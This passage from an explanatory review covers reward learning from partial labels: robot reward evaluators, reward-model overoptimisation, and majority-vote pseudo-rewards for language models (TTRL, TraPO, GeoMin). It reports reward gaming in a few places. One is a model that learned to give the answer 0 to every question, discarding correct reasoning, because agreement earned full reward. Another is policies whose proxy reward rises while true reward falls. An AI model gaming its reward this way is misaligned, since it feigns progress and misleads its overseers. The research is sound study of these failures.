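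Those two models come from *RoboReward* (2026), which also found that the larger one was more accurate than 21 other models, including much bigger general ones. The general models' accuracy varied widely between robots and scenes. This suggests that real reward labels still add information that pretraining lacks. However, both comparisons used test data from the RoboReward project, which may have favoured its own models.

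Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, separately tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. Their survey classifies GIFT, but the test includes none of the three methods above. When the best evaluators compared whole runs, they gave the highest final score to the most complete run at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for random choice.

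Scoring individual steps was much harder. When a robot lost progress, for instance by dropping an object, GPT-6.1 Sol detected 36% of the losses when comparing two images at a time and 24% when given them in sequence. The smaller RoboReward model detected only 4%. General models flagged misplaced objects as setbacks barely more often than they flagged other steps. Misplacing an object involves the same grasping, carrying and releasing as placing it correctly. None of the evaluators could indicate that the camera didn't show enough to judge, and many still predicted progress when no task evidence was visible.

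Liang and colleagues also warn that a reward predictor built on a pretrained model inherits that model's biases. If a person scored a random sample of the robot's recorded steps, the correction used by Sonabend-W and colleagues could remove systematic errors from a language model's scores in visited states, but not in the unvisited conservatory.

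## Language models trained with rewards on only some outputs

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the episode ends when the answer is complete. The whole answer usually gets a single reward, based on a person's judgement or on checking the final result against a known solution.

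People can judge only a small fraction of the answers a model writes during training, so a reward predictor has to score the rest. A program can check millions of answers to mathematics questions, but only if somebody has supplied the correct solutions.

An answer is unlabelled if the model has written it but nobody has scored it. A kind of answer absent from the labelled data, such as a new way of flattering the reader, corresponds to an unvisited state. Language models have an advantage over the watering robot because their transitions are known, since adding a given token to a text always gives the same longer text. A person can therefore write an unfamiliar kind of answer and score it before any model produces one. This advantage disappears when the model searches the web or talks to a user, because the search results and the user's replies can't be known in advance.

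### Predicted reward rises while true reward falls

Developers commonly train the reward predictor on comparisons between pairs of answers, as Christiano and colleagues did with clips of robot behaviour in 2017. Measuring what happens when a model optimises such a predictor requires the true rewards of a huge number of answers, which are too expensive to collect from people.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human labellers with a reward predictor of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller predictors, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs. They then optimised answers against the smaller predictors, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest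 predicted reward.

With both methods, the predicted reward kept rising, while the true reward rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gain in true reward was close to

- d · (α − β · d) for best-of-n sampling
- d · (α − β · log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the predictor and its training data. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n sampling gains the most at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. At d = 4, the entire gain is gone. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

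If the true reward and the prediction errors were normally distributed and independent of each other, answers with higher predicted reward would still have higher true reward on average, so the decline would not occur. If the two also had equal variance, the true reward would rise on average by half as much as the predicted reward. The decline therefore suggests that the errors are more extreme than a normal distribution would produce, or that they depend on the kind of answer, as with the shared bias towards lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

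Larger predictors and more labels both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, predictors of every size did little better than chance. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the true reward at a given distance from the original policy. It had much the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. This is consistent with Fluri and colleagues' proof that such a penalty doesn't make every labelled dataset safe.

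Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward predictor. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too.

### How much more comparisons help

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their theoretical model, each answer has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ. If K is the largest KL divergence allowed, the average gain is at most

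σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The comparisons provide no information about any other answer, so choosing one brings no expected gain, and no policy can do better than picking the best of the compared answers. With p = 1 and no limit from K, increasing M from 10,000 to a million raises the maximum gain only from 4.5σ to 5.4σ. The formula also suggests letting K grow in proportion to log M, since faster growth risks overoptimisation.

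To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter predictor as the source of true rewards and trained predictors with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They tested these predictors on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. The highest true reward grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), plus a constant. For the smallest predictor, a curve based on log M fitted almost equally well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

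The prompts in this test were new, but the answers came from the same language model as the labelled ones, so the results don't show how a predictor scores unfamiliar kinds of answer. The reinforcement learning runs of Gao and colleagues come closer to testing this, because training changes how the model writes. The error bound in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) includes a term for this problem. This term covers the shift from the earlier policies that wrote the labelled answers to the current policy, and is separate from the error due to a limited sample of prompts and answers.

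### Filling in rewards by majority vote

When answers are checkable but the correct solution is missing, a model's own answers can supply a filled-in reward. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, use the following procedure:

1. Generate 64 answers to a question.
2. Take the most common final result as the label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to each answer with that result and 0 to the others.
4. Train the model on 32 of the answers, then repeat with the updated model.

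They applied it to the questions from four tests without using the correct solutions. AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500 are mathematics tests, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
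| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

A model trained this way can outperform a majority vote of the original model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a single answer after training was more accurate on average than that vote.

Zuo and colleagues attribute part of this success to what they call a "lucky hit". When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the voted labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Even when the voted label was wrong, most wrong answers didn't match it, so they correctly received a reward of 0.

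The 92% is less reassuring than it seems because, whenever the label is wrong, every answer that receives a reward of 1 is also wrong, and training makes those answers more likely. The high figure also depends on wrong answers differing from one another. *DecomposeRL* (2026) uses majority votes to fill in missing labels when a model checks factual claims. If the only possible verdicts are true and false, a wrong majority reverses every reward.

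### When the majority is wrong

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12. A model answers 21 in 40% of its attempts, 12 in 30%, and other numbers in the rest. With enough attempts, the vote almost always gives 21.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive what happens if training fully optimises this reward with a KL penalty of strength β. A majority answer with probability p then has the new probability

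p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The table shows three such rounds with β = 1, using the policy from the previous round as the new reference each time.

| Round | Answers 21 | Answers 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 64% | 18% |
| 2 | 83% | 8% |
| 3 | 93% | 3% |

The average filled-in reward rises from 0.40 to 0.93, while the average true reward falls from 0.30 to 0.03. With the correct label, the first round would instead have raised the share of correct answers from 30% to 54%. Actual training takes smaller steps, but He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer stays the same and each step makes it more likely, its probability approaches 100%.

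Taking more votes doesn't correct a model that usually gives the wrong answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the error due to a small number of votes from the error that remains with unlimited votes. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one 40% of the time. A majority vote over 11 answers is wrong about 75% of the time, and one over 101 answers is wrong about 98% of the time. Without outside information, you generally can't tell whether a confident majority is correct.

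In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 questions of AIME 2025. Agreement among its answers rose towards 100%, while its accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. The drop in accuracy was small, but the rising agreement would have looked like progress to anyone without the solutions.

When rewards depend on a vote among a model's own attempts, the model can also learn to give the same winning answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a version of Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions, that gave the final answer 0 to unrelated problems. In two examples, its reasoning contained the correct result but then discarded it. Because all the attempts agreed on 0, they received the full reward.

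Several methods try to make the votes more reliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) requires stronger agreement before it rewards an answer, and also identifies answers to discourage. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also uses rephrased versions of each question, and its votes stayed accurate in runs where the accuracy of ordinary voting fell sharply. But requiring stronger agreement wouldn't catch the answer 21 after the third round, and rephrasing would help only if the mistake depended on the wording. According to *MS-TTRL* (2026), most methods of this kind still depend on how often an answer appears.

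### Why wrong votes often do little harm

The example covers only one question, but a model trains on many questions together, and all of them change the same parameters. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that with typical batch sizes, a question's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it.

The effect of these errors therefore depends on whether they push the parameters in the same direction across questions. If they are unrelated, the total error from B questions grows in proportion to √B, while the useful signal the questions share grows in proportion to B. With 256 questions instead of one, the error becomes 16 times smaller relative to the signal. Errors that share a direction grow as fast as the signal, so larger batches don't reduce them relative to it.

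The researchers compared the parameter updates from majority votes with those from the correct solutions, using the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means that they point the same way. After correction for sampling noise, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error for all five models tested. They then tried other rewards on the answers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

| Reward | Cosine with the true update |
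|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.997 |
| True rewards, 20% reversed at random | 1.011 |
| True rewards, 20% reversed according to answer length | 0.287 |
| Trained reward predictor | 0.982 |

The value above 1 is due to estimation error. The trained predictor, an existing model called GRM-Llama3.2-3B, did slightly but measurably worse than 1. Its errors were much more similar across questions than the votes' errors, because it favours certain kinds of answer whatever the question. A deviation this small hardly matters in one update, but the effect of this bias can accumulate over many updates, which may be how overoptimisation begins.

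The final models can differ even when single updates match. After Qwen3-4B-Base was trained for 20 steps, its accuracy on MATH-500 when voting over 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with true rewards. Wilson and colleagues also found that errors from successive steps shared a small common component, so the errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated ones would.

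In longer runs, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 questions. Rewards filled in by majority vote at first worked as well as true rewards, but accuracy later fell while the filled-in reward kept rising. Even with the most stable settings they found, performance collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

The model avoided this collapse when trained on 128 questions or fewer, but not when trained on 512 or more. In one experiment, the researchers trained it on 32 questions, chosen so that its initial majority answer was wrong for nearly all of them. The model learned those wrong answers, yet its scores on two other tests improved. The researchers suggest that a small training set changes the model only locally. This is consistent with the failure on AIME 2025, where Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on the training questions themselves.

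### Using a few labelled questions to choose which votes to trust

In the semi-supervised case, *TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses questions with known solutions to decide which majority votes to accept. In each pass through the data, it records the share of answers that are correct for each labelled question and the share that agree with the majority for each unlabelled question. It accepts the unlabelled questions whose records have the highest cosine similarity to the average record of the trusted questions.

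Suppose the average share of correct answers on labelled questions rises from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6. An unlabelled question has a similarity of 0.999 if agreement on it rises from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.8, and 0.93 if agreement stays at 0.9.

This test could still accept a question whose majority answer is wrong. In the example with the wrong answer 21, agreement rises from 0.40 to 0.64 to 0.83, giving a similarity of 0.99. To reduce this risk, the method first trains the model only on labelled questions. During this warm-up, rising agreement on an unlabelled question can't come from rewarding the model's own majority answer, although it can once the question has been accepted.

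Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different numbers of labelled and unlabelled mathematics questions. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests and on three tests of other subjects.

| Training | Labelled | Unlabelled | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 45,000 | 38.2% | 52.4% |
| True rewards | 1,000 | 0 | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| True rewards and all votes | 1,000 | 3,000 | 39.2% | 50.2% |
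| TraPO | 1,000 | 3,000 | 42.6% | 56.1% |
| True rewards | 4,000 | 0 | 43.1% | 56.7% |
| TraPO | 4,000 | 12,000 | 45.6% | 59.7% |
| True rewards | 45,000 | 0 | 45.5% | 57.3% |

In mathematics, training on 1,000 labelled questions worked slightly better than training on 45,000 unlabelled ones. Adding 3,000 unlabelled questions without selecting among them didn't help, so TraPO's gain came from its selection. With 4,000 labels, TraPO matched the average score of a model trained with 45,000. According to the abstract, TraPO beat that model on every test, but in the detailed results it scored lower on AIME 2024 (24.3% against 25.1%) and AMC (60.0% against 62.0%).

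In another experiment, which resembles the half-sensored room, all 1,000 labelled questions were about mathematics and all 1,000 unlabelled ones were about other subjects. On the other subjects, the model scored 56.9% when trained with TraPO, 45.8% when trained on every vote, and 57.8% when all 2,000 questions had labels. Labels in one subject can therefore help identify reliable votes in another, at least when the model already has some ability in both.

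A later method, *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), uses the model's internal features instead of its record over time. It learns how these features differ between correct and incorrect answers to labelled questions, then uses the difference to judge the votes on unlabelled ones. It beat the strongest competing methods by 4.1% and, with 10% of the labels, did better than full supervision.

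### What pretraining contributes

Unlike the watering robot, which began with no knowledge of plants, a language model has already learned from a lot of text, and majority voting depends on this knowledge. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45 percentage points on the easiest questions and 17 on the hardest.

Models also differ in how long they can train on their own votes before collapsing. In tests by He and colleagues, rewards became almost entirely wrong by step 40 for the Llama-3.1-8B base model and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. For a related Qwen model with further training in reasoning, more than 80% of rewards stayed correct throughout. Models that took longer to collapse also tended to gain more from training with true rewards.

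Pretraining makes the benchmark scores harder to interpret. Wilson and colleagues point out that Qwen models can improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness, much as Li, Misra and colleagues' agents did in offline reinforcement learning. Tests on other models therefore help show whether the filled-in rewards mattered. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training without labels collapsed within tens of steps, while TraPO kept improving, much as training with true rewards did.
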